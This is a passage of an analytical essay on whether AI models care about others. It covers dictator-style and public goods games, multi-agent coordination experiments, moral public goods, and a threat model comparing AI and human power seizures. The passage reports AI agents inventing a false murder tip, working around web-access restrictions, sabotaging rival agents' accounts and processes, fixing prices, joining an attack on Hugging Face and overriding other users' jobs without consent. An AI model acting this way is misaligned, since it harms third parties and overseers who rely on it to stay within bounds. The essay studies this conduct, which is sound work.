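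This gives the company a reason to train and supervise its models well, but it doesn't make the model care about strangers. That may be enough for many purposes, since people often care more about how a model behaves than why. But it depends on somebody noticing when a model behaves badly. Anthropic, which can read its models' records, took ten weeks to find a false murder tip. A company's reputation also depends most on its customers, so it protects strangers less when a model harms them while doing what a customer wanted.

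Anyone who cares mainly about results has a better reply. If models never get hungry, it does no harm that hunger might corrupt them. Towns sometimes bring in a judge from elsewhere because the judge has no local relatives, and nobody complains that this judge's fairness is untested. The comparison fails if the model's work creates its own temptations, as an instruction to maximise profit seems to do.

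### What we can learn without a human comparison

Nobody has watched a group of people do these jobs under the same instructions, so the evidence can't show that models behave worse than people. If a hundred business students ran the vending simulation for a prize, quite a few would probably fix prices too. The evidence can still show that a model sometimes lies to suppliers or acts against its stated principles, that one model behaves worse than another, or that a threat makes the same model behave worse.

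Published incidents are also a poor guide to how often models misbehave. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of records Anthropic reviewed, or the share of runs in which incidents occurred.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found four of the more serious break-ins, involving seven runs. Almost none of the runs it searched gave a model the same opportunity, so the low count is limited reassurance. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A model can therefore behave well in nearly all its runs and still behave very badly in a particular situation. The same is true of people, which is why the lost-wallet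 researchers put everyone in the same situation.

A similar experiment would be easy to run for the task behind the murder tip. Researchers could hire temporary workers, give them the same instructions and copies of the same web pages, and count how many invented a witness. Even if the model invented witnesses on a smaller share of pages, it could send more false tips by covering more pages. Suppose the rate were one page in 1,000 for the workers and one in 10,000 for the model. If the workers covered 100,000 pages and the model covered 10 million, the workers would send 100 false tips and the model 1,000.

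## Whether groups of models avoid bad equilibria

If agents who care more reach better joint outcomes, groups of generous models should avoid the bad equilibria that selfish players fall into. In an early test in 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had successive generations of models play a donor game. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to give to one another, while groups of GPT-4o ended up giving nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simulation of shared resources such as a fishery, smaller models used up the stock "despite good intentions". Later experiments make it easier to tell whether a group failed because it lacked care or because it lacked something else.

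### Where care made the difference

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) places 225 copies of a model in a simulated city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. Residents are happiest in a half-full block, and prefer a block slightly over half full to one slightly under. The best arrangement has 25 residents in every block, but selfish residents leave the emptier blocks for the fuller ones.

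Suppose one block has 20 residents, each with a satisfaction of 0.8, and another has 30, each with 0.9. Someone who moves from the first to the second gains 0.08 but lowers the total satisfaction of their old and new neighbours by 1.36. A care weight of 0.06 is enough to make them stay.

Cities of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 86% of the highest possible total satisfaction. Cities of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 100%, and over half of Gemini's moves raised the total without making the agent that moved more satisfied. Adding a public message board raised o1-mini's result to 93% but hardly changed o3-mini's. However, the instructions told every agent to consider the city's satisfaction as well as its own, so the experiment may partly measure how models interpret that instruction. Although its city reached 100%, DeepSeek-R1 had contributed nothing to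 the pot in Li and Shirado's single games.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members couldn't. Each agent then contributed up to 20 tokens to a pot that grew by 60%. If all seven join the same group, an agent needs a care weight of 0.56 to contribute.

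Copies of Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 people gave in the experiment the game was based on. Copies of o1-mini contributed 5.4, and they chose the group with rewards and punishments only 28% of the time. They earned 39.8 tokens each per round, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Llama's copies earned 46.8. This was a failure to care about others. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing let it maximise its own payoff.

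People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. That was harmless for Llama, whose groups had no free riders to punish. It could matter in a mixed group, because Povey worried that altruistic people punish too little to deter selfish ones.

### A fair share, needed or not

Cooperation can also come from habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a game about preventing a shared disaster. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

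A group that reaches the target exactly keeps 120 units for certain, while a group that pays nothing keeps 240 × (1 − *p*) on average. So the group should pay nothing when the risk *p* is below one half and reach the target when it is above. But even at high risk, nobody gains by paying if the others don't. The high-risk game therefore resembles a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one.

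Four of the models paid about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, at every risk above zero. At a 90% risk this works very well if everybody does it, while human groups in the original experiment reached the target in only half of their games. At a 10% risk it is wasteful, because each player keeps 20 units but could have expected to keep 36 by paying nothing.

Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero. Those payments protected nobody, so concern for others can't explain them. When told that only its own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 at a 10% risk.

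The models were no better at adapting to partners. When scripted partners never paid or always paid the maximum, the best response was to keep everything, but no model did so. The models played the best response in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the fair share.

When players pay exactly their fair share, a single player who pays less can make the group miss the target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When a copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually paid nothing in the last round, replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. Any of the five remaining Gemini players could have covered the missing 2 units by paying 4, but only if it had anticipated the shortfall. Groups that included Grok 4.20 usually succeeded because Grok paid far more than its fair share.

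Huynh and colleagues then simulated what happens when agents copy whichever model earns more. Within one group, the player who pays least always earns most, since everyone faces the same catastrophe. If the whole population is a single group of six, copying therefore spreads the model that pays least. At a 90% risk, groups formed this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a larger population whose groups kept mixing, copying favoured Gemini's strategy of paying a fair share at moderate and high risk.

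### Agents that work for someone

A deployed agent usually acts for a user. If it puts that user's interests far ahead of everyone else's, it will make the same choices as a selfish person, even if it would give away all its own money in a dictator game. When every user has such an agent, the models' generosity may have no effect on the outcome.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the most dramatic example. Three copies of a Claude model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't know about one another. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Although no agent stood to gain anything for itself, they disabled rivals' accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rivals' programs and disguised their own code as someone else's.

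How these fights ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Truces came when the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions, so the fights were partly due to a lack of information. In several runs, Mythos 5's agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave way. This ended the fight, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for.

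*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied more ordinary conflicts. It compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had an agent and the agents could message one another. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get their changes into a release before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

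| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all / one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all / one each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Software release | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a meal or trip for a group in which one person had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

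A single agent may do better than a team because it has no favourite among the users, or because it sees all their requests in one place. The remedies help to separate these explanations. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own, and teams of every size did better, even when the leader could only give advice. Completely loyal agents would have ignored advice that went against their users' interests. For the software release, Opus 5's agents got close to the best possible result once they knew the manager's order of priorities, so they seem to have been willing to give way to higher priorities.

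Many agents also did nothing. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

If anything, the clinic's agents were not pushy enough. Fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone's routine appointment. When Opus 5's agents missed a patient's deadline, it was usually because they had booked a later day instead. Both a ruthless agent and an impartial one would have moved the routine appointment. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, along with some advice on following through, raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent.

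The personal assistants' main problem was unread messages. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran them without changes.

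In the computing-budget task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did (another Claude model judged what counted as consent). Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Someone who judges values by respect for other people's work would therefore prefer Opus 5, though a person who cares only about results might want it to interfere a little.

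### When safety is nobody's job

Teams can also do worse when every member has the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either one Claude model or a team of nine copies, with one manager and eight programmers, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the builders had to choose how to trade lives against money.

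Teams of Claude Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single copy's. The teams missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test, and each missed case was fatal according to the task description. Treating a patient cost $3,500 more than discharging them. The gap in detection rates was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, at 3 points.

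The same model made safer choices when it worked alone, so a lack of care probably doesn't explain the teams' choices. Srinivasan and colleagues point to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice the harm, and less likely to try to fix it when they noticed it. These differences statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on that task, but they explain the news results less well.

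This could happen even among perfect altruists. Suppose that testing the whole program leaves a programmer worse off by 1 unit, and that patients are worse off by 100 units if nobody does it. A programmer who cares about patients as much as about itself should test if the chance that nobody else will is above 1%. If it thinks each of the other seven has a 50% chance of testing, the chance that none will is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, so it doesn't test. If all eight reason this way, nobody tests. The models may not have calculated anything like this. They may just have kept to the tasks they were given, which is usually what we want from them.

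In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer, the safety lead, was responsible for meeting them and could change any file. The written requirements seem to have made the programmers more cautious, while the safety lead made the team more likely to test the program and fix the problems it found. An ethics lead with authority over the team also worked when groups of Opus 4.1 instances wrote consulting proposals.

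Peer review among the programmers didn't reliably help, even when it focused on safety, and neither did telling each programmer that it was personally responsible. When everyone is responsible, each programmer can still expect another to check, whereas a safety lead has been assigned that job.

### The trouble with copies

There are good reasons to expect models to coordinate better than people. People in a group vary a lot in ability, and many voters don't understand the economics of the policies they vote on. Copies of a model are equally able, can often guess what the others will do, and can exchange long messages in seconds. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) mentions that dozens of Claude agents worked together to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

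Similar models seem to coordinate better. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared 276 pairings of 23 open models, measuring how alike the two models' internal activity was when they read the same text. In a game where one player guesses a secret word from the other's hint, the most similar pairs guessed about 66% more words than the least similar. Similar pairs also earned more in a public goods game, and differences in ability or size didn't explain the pattern. But similar pairs came up with fewer distinct ideas when they wrote stories and poems together.

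A lack of variety can cause problems outside poetry too. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents send jobs to two servers. At the final decision, nine jobs remained, and the larger server could take six and the smaller one two. When copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 knew how the larger server could recover from a failure and saw that it was working again, all nine chose it in each of 24 groups. Each time, three jobs failed and the smaller server went unused.

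This outcome wasn't an equilibrium, because any agent could have done better by switching to the smaller server. It would have been certain to finish its job, instead of having a two-thirds chance, so both selfish and altruistic agents had reason to switch. But if all nine had switched, only two jobs would have finished, so the agents needed a way to make different choices. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents were each given a different number, without being told what it was for, they spread their jobs out more and finished more of them.

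In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. In another, groups of four had to choose between two options when each member held a different part of the evidence. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

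Communication also helps less than might be expected. Anthropic notes that an agent needs about as much effort to pass on what it knows as to act on it. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81% versus 70%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

Agents that coordinate well may harm others by doing so. When Anthropic told between three and eight agents selling the same product to maximise their own profits, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the researchers removed every direct communication channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public list. This coordination lets the sellers escape a prisoner's dilemma by charging customers more.

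Concern among models can have the same effect. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own families better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated them worse. They also describe an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some had sacrificed their own scores to test techniques for the rest. Cassel and colleagues aren't sure the agents cared about one another, since they may have seen the whole swarm as themselves, but the effect on Hugging Face was much the same either way.

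### Back to the stag hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents (2025)*, four models from different families played a stag hunt. They never coordinated without communication. They did much better when each could send a single word, and "stag" appeared in 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Exchanging single words is unlikely to have made the models kinder, but it let each model predict what the others would do.

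Caring about a partner can still reduce how confident an agent needs to be that the partner will cooperate. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two agents share a task and each can either make a query, which carries a penalty, or work with what it has. Each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it gets -0.10 and the other gets 0.50. A selfish agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will, while the threshold for a perfect altruist is 30%. But as with the two hunters, even the altruist won't query if it is convinced that its partner won't.

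By this test, o1-mini's free riding was a failure of care, and o3-mini's crowding in the city probably was too. Roles were the main cause of the missed sepsis cases, and information was the main cause of the forgotten dinner requests. The idle server and Qwen's missed final payment were failures of expectation, because avoiding them required the other agents to predict what their partners were about to do. The agents fought over programming languages both because they gave other users' wishes too little weight and because they misunderstood why their rivals were in the way.

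Developers can fix problems caused by roles and information by redesigning the team, as in several of these experiments. Problems caused by agents' loyalty to their own users are harder to fix when the agents belong to different people. A developer could train its agents to give more weight to other agents' users, but a user who keeps losing out may switch to a more loyal agent. This would be the same process that favoured the stingiest model in the single group of six.

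## How selfish and shared aims would divide very large resources

If users keep switching to whichever agent is most loyal to them, what AI systems do with the world's wealth will depend on what those users want. Barnett made a forecast along these lines in 2023. It supposes that developers succeed in building AI systems that do what people want, and works out what would follow:

1. These systems will work for particular people and make them enormously richer.
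2. People spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends, and they still do so although they are many times richer than their ancestors.
3. So most of the new wealth will go on consumption, and only a small part on moral ideals.
4. Beings who can't buy anything, such as farm animals, will get only as much protection as people with money choose to give them.

Developers could instead build AI systems that work for everyone's good, but Barnett expects few people to buy them, because employers normally want workers who work for *them*. AI systems would presumably obey the law, but selfish people also obey it for fear of punishment, and today's law allows factory farming.

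Barnett doesn't think selfish spending is bad in itself. If everyone is rich, it isn't obviously worse for people to buy things for themselves than for each other. But selfish spending could harm beings without money. For example, AI systems might turn out to work better if they can suffer, and their owners would then profit from the suffering, much as shoppers now benefit from cheap meat.

In a February 2024 addition to *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), Barnett wrote that the forces shaping consumption seem to matter more than moral values for what happens to the resources of space. He expects people to settle other stars mainly for a return on their investment, rather than to fill the universe with happy beings, as a utilitarian might want.

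### Whether selfish wants run out

The reader who worried more about moral and strategic errors than about selfishness couldn't imagine what people would buy for themselves if each owned a large part of a solar system. In this reader's view, less than 1% of it might satisfy 99% of their selfish wants, and moral aims could absorb the rest because more resources could always support more happy lives. Barnett answered that people today don't clearly give away a larger share than their much poorer ancestors did. The recent fall in American giving is consistent with that.

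Economists usually assume that the value of money to a person grows with its logarithm, an assumption that *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism* (Quiggin, 2023) traces back to Daniel Bernoulli. On this assumption, going from $8 billion to $16 billion is worth as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. Each extra dollar is worth less than the one before but is always worth something, which supports Barnett's doubt that people can ever have all they want for themselves. But how people would divide their money also depends on how quickly the value of giving falls as more is given.

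Suppose someone gives away 1.7% of $80,000 and then becomes a thousand times richer. The table shows what they would give under three assumptions, all of which fit what they gave before.

| Value of an extra dollar spent on oneself | Value of an extra dollar given away | Share of $80 million given away |
|---|---|---|
| Halves when spending doubles | Halves when giving doubles | 1.7% |
| Falls to a quarter when spending doubles | Halves when giving doubles | 79% |
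| Halves when spending doubles | Never falls | 99.9% |

If each extra dollar of giving loses value as fast as each extra dollar of selfish spending, the two keep growing together as the person gets richer. If giving never loses value, the person never spends more than about $79,000 on themselves, though they would still enjoy having more. So Barnett could be right that selfish wants never run out and still be wrong about the future. We can't tell from ordinary household budgets which assumption is true, because all three people's budgets look the same at $80,000.

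The closest thing to a test is how the very rich spend their money. Another reader guessed that billionaires spend about 10% of their income on altruism, which is well above the typical household's share but far below 79%. But billionaires may differ from other people in more than their wealth, and some plan to give most of their money away when they die.

Barnett replied that someone who keeps 90% is still mostly selfish, and that such a split wouldn't make the future 90% worthless and 10% wonderful. The selfish spending might do harm that the rest can't make up for, as when a country builds a huge factory-farming industry and spends a little on making it less cruel. The reader expected such side effects to matter less as technology improves, since the cheapest way to make meat will probably end up not involving animals. Better technology wouldn't help if suffering made AI systems more productive.

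Selfish wants may also grow because people invent new things to want. In 1800 no amount of money could buy antibiotics. Trammell points out in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that economists almost never assume that a consumer limited to some of the available goods could become as well off as one who can buy them all. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks new goods have historically slowed, but not stopped, the fall in the value of extra consumption.

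The desire for status is harder to satisfy, because someone who wants the largest estate has to keep outbidding rivals. But competition for status could leave more resources for moral aims. One of Barnett's critics imagined that 90% of people compete for fashionable land on Earth or the best-looking stars, while the other 10% cheaply buy the computing power that nobody else wants and use it to do good. This would not work if people started competing for status by owning the most computing power.

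Others hope that people will reflect and become more generous, but there is little evidence that reflection has this effect. Barnett expects ordinary buyers, who mostly don't want to revise their preferences, to shape the future more than reflection will.

### Voting for what nobody would do alone

Even if people stay selfish, they might spend far more on moral aims together than separately. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* describes a society of ten million rich people and ten million poor people, in which each rich person is 100 times as wealthy as each poor person. A rich person can donate $100, or support a law that transfers $100 from each rich person to a poor one.

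As in the earlier charity example, a rich person will donate only if their care weight is above 0.01. The law costs them the same $100 but helps ten million people, so they will support it at any care weight above about one in a billion. So someone who never gives to charity may sincerely vote for a tax to help the poor.

Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020) introduced the term "moral public good" for things like this poverty relief, though Milton Friedman had described the problem earlier. Christiano compares giving to charity with contributing to a local park, where the giver wants the whole park but can pay for only a tiny part of it. On this view, small donations are weak evidence of how much people want the result.

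One commenter doubted this, having never heard of countries cooperating on foreign aid as they do on pollution, disease and weapons. Perhaps donors mostly want to feel like good people. The commenter later admitted overlooking the World Bank and the international target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. So some coordination on aid exists, but 0.7% is a modest target for people who supposedly want to end world poverty.

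### Three ways to spend $100 trillion

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies the idea to much larger resources. In its simplest example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations.

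If people act separately, each uses one galaxy to make simulations. If they all switch to a shared aim that each values a thousandth as much per galaxy, each gets a million galaxies devoted to it, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

A more detailed version gives everybody the same preferences:

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is a person's spending on their own basics (food, shelter and ordinary luxuries), *y* is their spending on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everyone's combined spending on the shared good. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion, or $10,000 each if they own equal shares.

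An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*) to *u*, an amount that falls as *x* rises, while an extra dollar of simulations always adds 0.025. These amounts are equal when *x* is 400, so a person choosing between the two buys $400 of basics and spends the rest on simulations. A dollar for the shared good adds only 0.000000000005, one five-billionth of what a dollar of simulations adds.

A single ruler who owned everything would therefore spend $400 on basics, nearly $100 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good. Ten billion equal owners who can't coordinate would each spend $400 on basics, $9,600 on simulations and nothing on the shared good. Together they would spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on simulations.

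Suppose they can agree to each pay the same amount towards the shared good. For each dollar one person gives, everyone else gives a dollar too, so the shared good gets $10 billion. That adds 10 billion × (5 × 10⁻¹²) = 0.05 to each person's *u*, twice as much as a dollar of simulations, so nobody buys simulations. They also cut spending on basics to $100, where the last dollar adds 0.05 too. That leaves each person $9,900 for the shared good, or $99 trillion in total.

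| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person's *u* rises from 260 without coordination to 505 with it. This works like the doubled pot, but with ten billion players instead of four, because each dollar paid in is worth as much to the group as $2 of simulations. Nobody in the example values anyone else's basics or simulations, so by that measure their care weight is 0, but they all weakly want the same thing.

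### Kinder people or better agreements

If these people valued the shared good ten times as much, they would still spend nothing on it without coordination, because a dollar spent on simulations would still be worth 500 million times more to them than a dollar spent on the shared good. With coordination, spending on the shared good would rise only from $99 trillion to $99.99 trillion.

Forethought concludes that how selfish or altruistic people are may not matter much, as long as they all care at least a bit. Their ability to coordinate and what they have in common may matter more. If so, people who want a better future might do more good by improving taxes and treaties than by making people kinder.

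But people still need to care about the shared good, and caring a tiny amount may not be enough. If they valued it less than half as much as they do in the example, even a perfect agreement would give it no resources.

The threshold also explains the case for spreading power widely. Because each person values a dollar of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar for the shared good, the agreement is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion people join. If 4 billion people owned everything, they would buy basics and simulations however well they organised themselves. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios as high as a few billion somewhat plausible. At the lower ratios, an agreement among thousands or millions of people could be enough.

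Spreading power helps only if people can still make one another pay for shared goods. Forethought therefore also warns against a future with millions of independent states, or one where owners fully control their resources. It favours broadly shared power under one or a few governments that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for.

### Getting everyone to pay

Everyone in the example would rather let the others pay. If one person kept their $10,000 while the rest contributed, that person's *u* would be 755 instead of 505. A compulsory tax prevents this, and all ten billion people would vote for it. In a real country, though, a majority can also tax the minority for goods the minority doesn't want.

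Forethought had hoped that very advanced AI would let people use voluntary contracts instead, by making deals easy to make and promises reliable, but it is now sceptical. In an assurance contract, for example, people agree to pay only if enough others sign. A single refusal ruins the deal if everyone has to sign, but if 90% is enough, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign.

Forethought considers 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. They can sign a contract that takes effect if at least 900 of them sign. Each signer then pays $1 and gets something worth $9 to them. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time.

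Larger groups can do much worse. If 100 million people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at a thousandth of a cent, success would give each signer $900 worth of benefit for $1, but the chance of success is about one in 100,000.

These figures assume that people decide once, at the same time, without knowing what the others choose. Real fundraising campaigns run for months and publish how much they have raised. Forethought has spent less time on contracts with several rounds and acknowledges that some version might work.

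If people can edit their own values, someone who expects to be offered a contract could first delete their concern for the shared good, and would then honestly refuse to sign. This serves their original values, because the others contribute and the good exists anyway. But if everybody does it, nobody will want to contribute.

Forethought's most speculative proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs no taxes or contracts. Suppose the universe, or a collection of universes, contains vast numbers of beings who make decisions much as we do. When someone pays for a shared good, that is evidence that many of these beings are doing the same, much as Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned about the blue button. Buying simulations of oneself is only evidence that the others are buying simulations of themselves, which are worthless to everyone else. The shared good is therefore a much better bargain,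 even for a lone ruler. Free riding has no advantage, because keeping the money is evidence that the others are keeping theirs. The proposal requires that enough such beings exist and want the same shared good. It also requires people to count what their choice is evidence of as a reason to act, even when the choice can't cause it, and many philosophers reject this.

### Wants that don't fit the formula

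People may put a fixed share of their money into moral aims, regardless of how much good that money does. Forethought thinks this fits how people behave today, because those who learn that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar rarely move much of their budget to it. If the share were 1.7%, the shared good would get $1.7 trillion of the $100 trillion under a single ruler, separate owners or a perfect agreement, and Barnett's forecast would be about right in all three cases.

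If both private and shared goods lose value as people get more of them, coordination usually helps, but spreading power without coordination does harm. Suppose each person's utility is *u* = √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is all of that person's private spending and *g* is total spending on the shared good. Ten thousand equal owners acting separately would put 0.0001% of their combined wealth into the shared good. A single ruler with the same wealth would put in 1%, because private spending loses value faster when it all goes to one person. Ten thousand owners acting together would put in 99%.

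A ruler can even spend more on shared goods than people who coordinate. Suppose everybody wants $1 million of private goods before they will spend anything on a shared one. A ruler with $100 trillion would spend $1 million on private goods and the rest on the shared good. If ten billion people split the same money equally, each would have $10,000 and spend all of it on private goods. The hope that rich people will run out of selfish wants can therefore conflict with the case for spreading power widely. But a ruler's favourite moral aim might be monstrous, and nobody could vote against it.

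### When the shared aim is a bad one

A shared aim can also be cruel. If ten billion people each gave the same small weight to seeing wrongdoers punished, they would spend $99 trillion on punishment instead of on harmless simulations. Althaus's pilot survey about hell suggests that this wish may not be rare.

Forethought also imagines people agreeing to leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which it considers to have no value. It would prefer selfish consumption to either outcome, but it doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. It adds that a group with strong shared wishes may be easier to threaten, since one threat can frighten all its members.

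The aim might also be too narrow. A nationalist who values a benefit to their country 100 times as much as one to the whole world would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. The smaller group pays a tenth as much, but each dollar spent on their country is worth 100 times as much to them.

Beings without money or votes can't join any of these agreements. If the people who can join especially value human-like minds, they may fill galaxies with happy humans and do nothing for other minds that could have been even happier. So Barnett's worry about beings without money applies even if people coordinate perfectly, unless concern for those beings is among their shared aims.

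### Preferences that nobody has seen

No one has ever owned resources on this scale, and Forethought says it is massively uncertain what people will want after such a change. It picked the 0.025 and the 5 × 10⁻¹² to illustrate how the choice works, so the $99 trillion isn't a forecast. But the example shows that Barnett's conclusion doesn't follow from selfishness alone. That conclusion also requires that people can't coordinate, have too little in common, or fix their moral spending at a small share regardless of what it achieves.

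Researchers could test now whether people divide their resources between selfish and moral aims in fixed shares. They could ask voters in rich countries how much tax they would accept to help distant strangers if every rich country charged the same rate, and give each group of voters a different figure for how much good a dollar would do. If support rises steeply with the good done, people don't have fixed shares, and better coordination should increase what they spend on moral aims. If support hardly changes, Barnett's forecast looks stronger. In either case, these voters still have ordinary living expenses, so their answers may not show what people with very large resources would choose.

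## Whether good values in today's models would last in more powerful ones

Barnett forecasts that people will own the new wealth and AI systems will do what those people want. A kind model could shape the far future more directly if it made the major decisions itself, either because people had handed them over or because it had seized power. It would have to stay kind through many rounds of training, and then once nobody could correct it.

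### The average agent and the usurper

In a January 2025 Forethought research note, Davidson asks whether it would be worse for a person to take over the world with AI's help or for an AI system to do it. He expects AI systems to be nicer than people on average, partly because of how people evolved and partly because people learn during their lives that they can benefit from selfishness when nobody notices. Developers can watch a model throughout its training and often read its reasoning, so they can reward kindness more consistently than any parent or court can.

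But a system that took over would probably have worse values than the average system. Suppose we score how good each agent's values are, with the average person at 0, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. People's scores have a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 2 because we know much less about what future systems will value. If the agents that seize power are those scoring below −1, they make up about 16% of each group. The people among them average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.1, so the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the people who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

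Davidson drew an unnumbered graph with this shape, then gave reasons to doubt it. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Average human usurper | Average AI usurper |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| AI systems vary only as much as people | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Only people below −2 seize power | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Seizing power depends mostly on something other than values | −0.5 | 0.1 |

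Davidson doubts that AI systems will want anything very strange, which fits the second row. He thinks people and models use much the same concepts, so a model's goals will probably be ones we recognise.

The third row reflects what sort of person becomes a dictator. Davidson expects self-obsessed and ruthless people to be the most likely to try. Some would also be cruel or vengeful, whereas an AI system with odd goals would have no reason to torture anyone for pleasure. But ruthless people often hurt others to get ahead, so a ruler with nothing left to gain might treat people better.

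In the last row, usurpers are the 16% of each group with the least respect for rules, and this respect is only weakly correlated (0.3) with how good their values are. Davidson thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good aims. In this example, the AI usurpers are better than the human ones if the correlation is below about 0.66. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

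A critic in the discussion of Forethought's note thought this left out extinction. Almost no capable person wants humanity to die out, but an AI system with unpredictable goals might kill everyone, and nobody could reverse that. Another reader answered that past tyrants needed other people, but we have never seen one who could replace everyone with AI workers and companions. The critic replied that people mostly want things from other people, whether love or submission. If so, even a cruel human ruler would probably keep some people alive, and their descendants might get a better government.

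### What automatic scores teach

Davidson's optimism about the average model assumes that developers keep rewarding kindness and honesty. He worries that future models will do most of their training in simulated workplaces, where a program scores them on whether their code runs. This might teach a model to make progress every minute, skip whatever the task doesn't require, and dislike seeing that it is late. These traits aren't cruel, but a system that cared mainly about them might waste much of the future on work that benefits nobody, even if it kept some kindness from the rest of its training.

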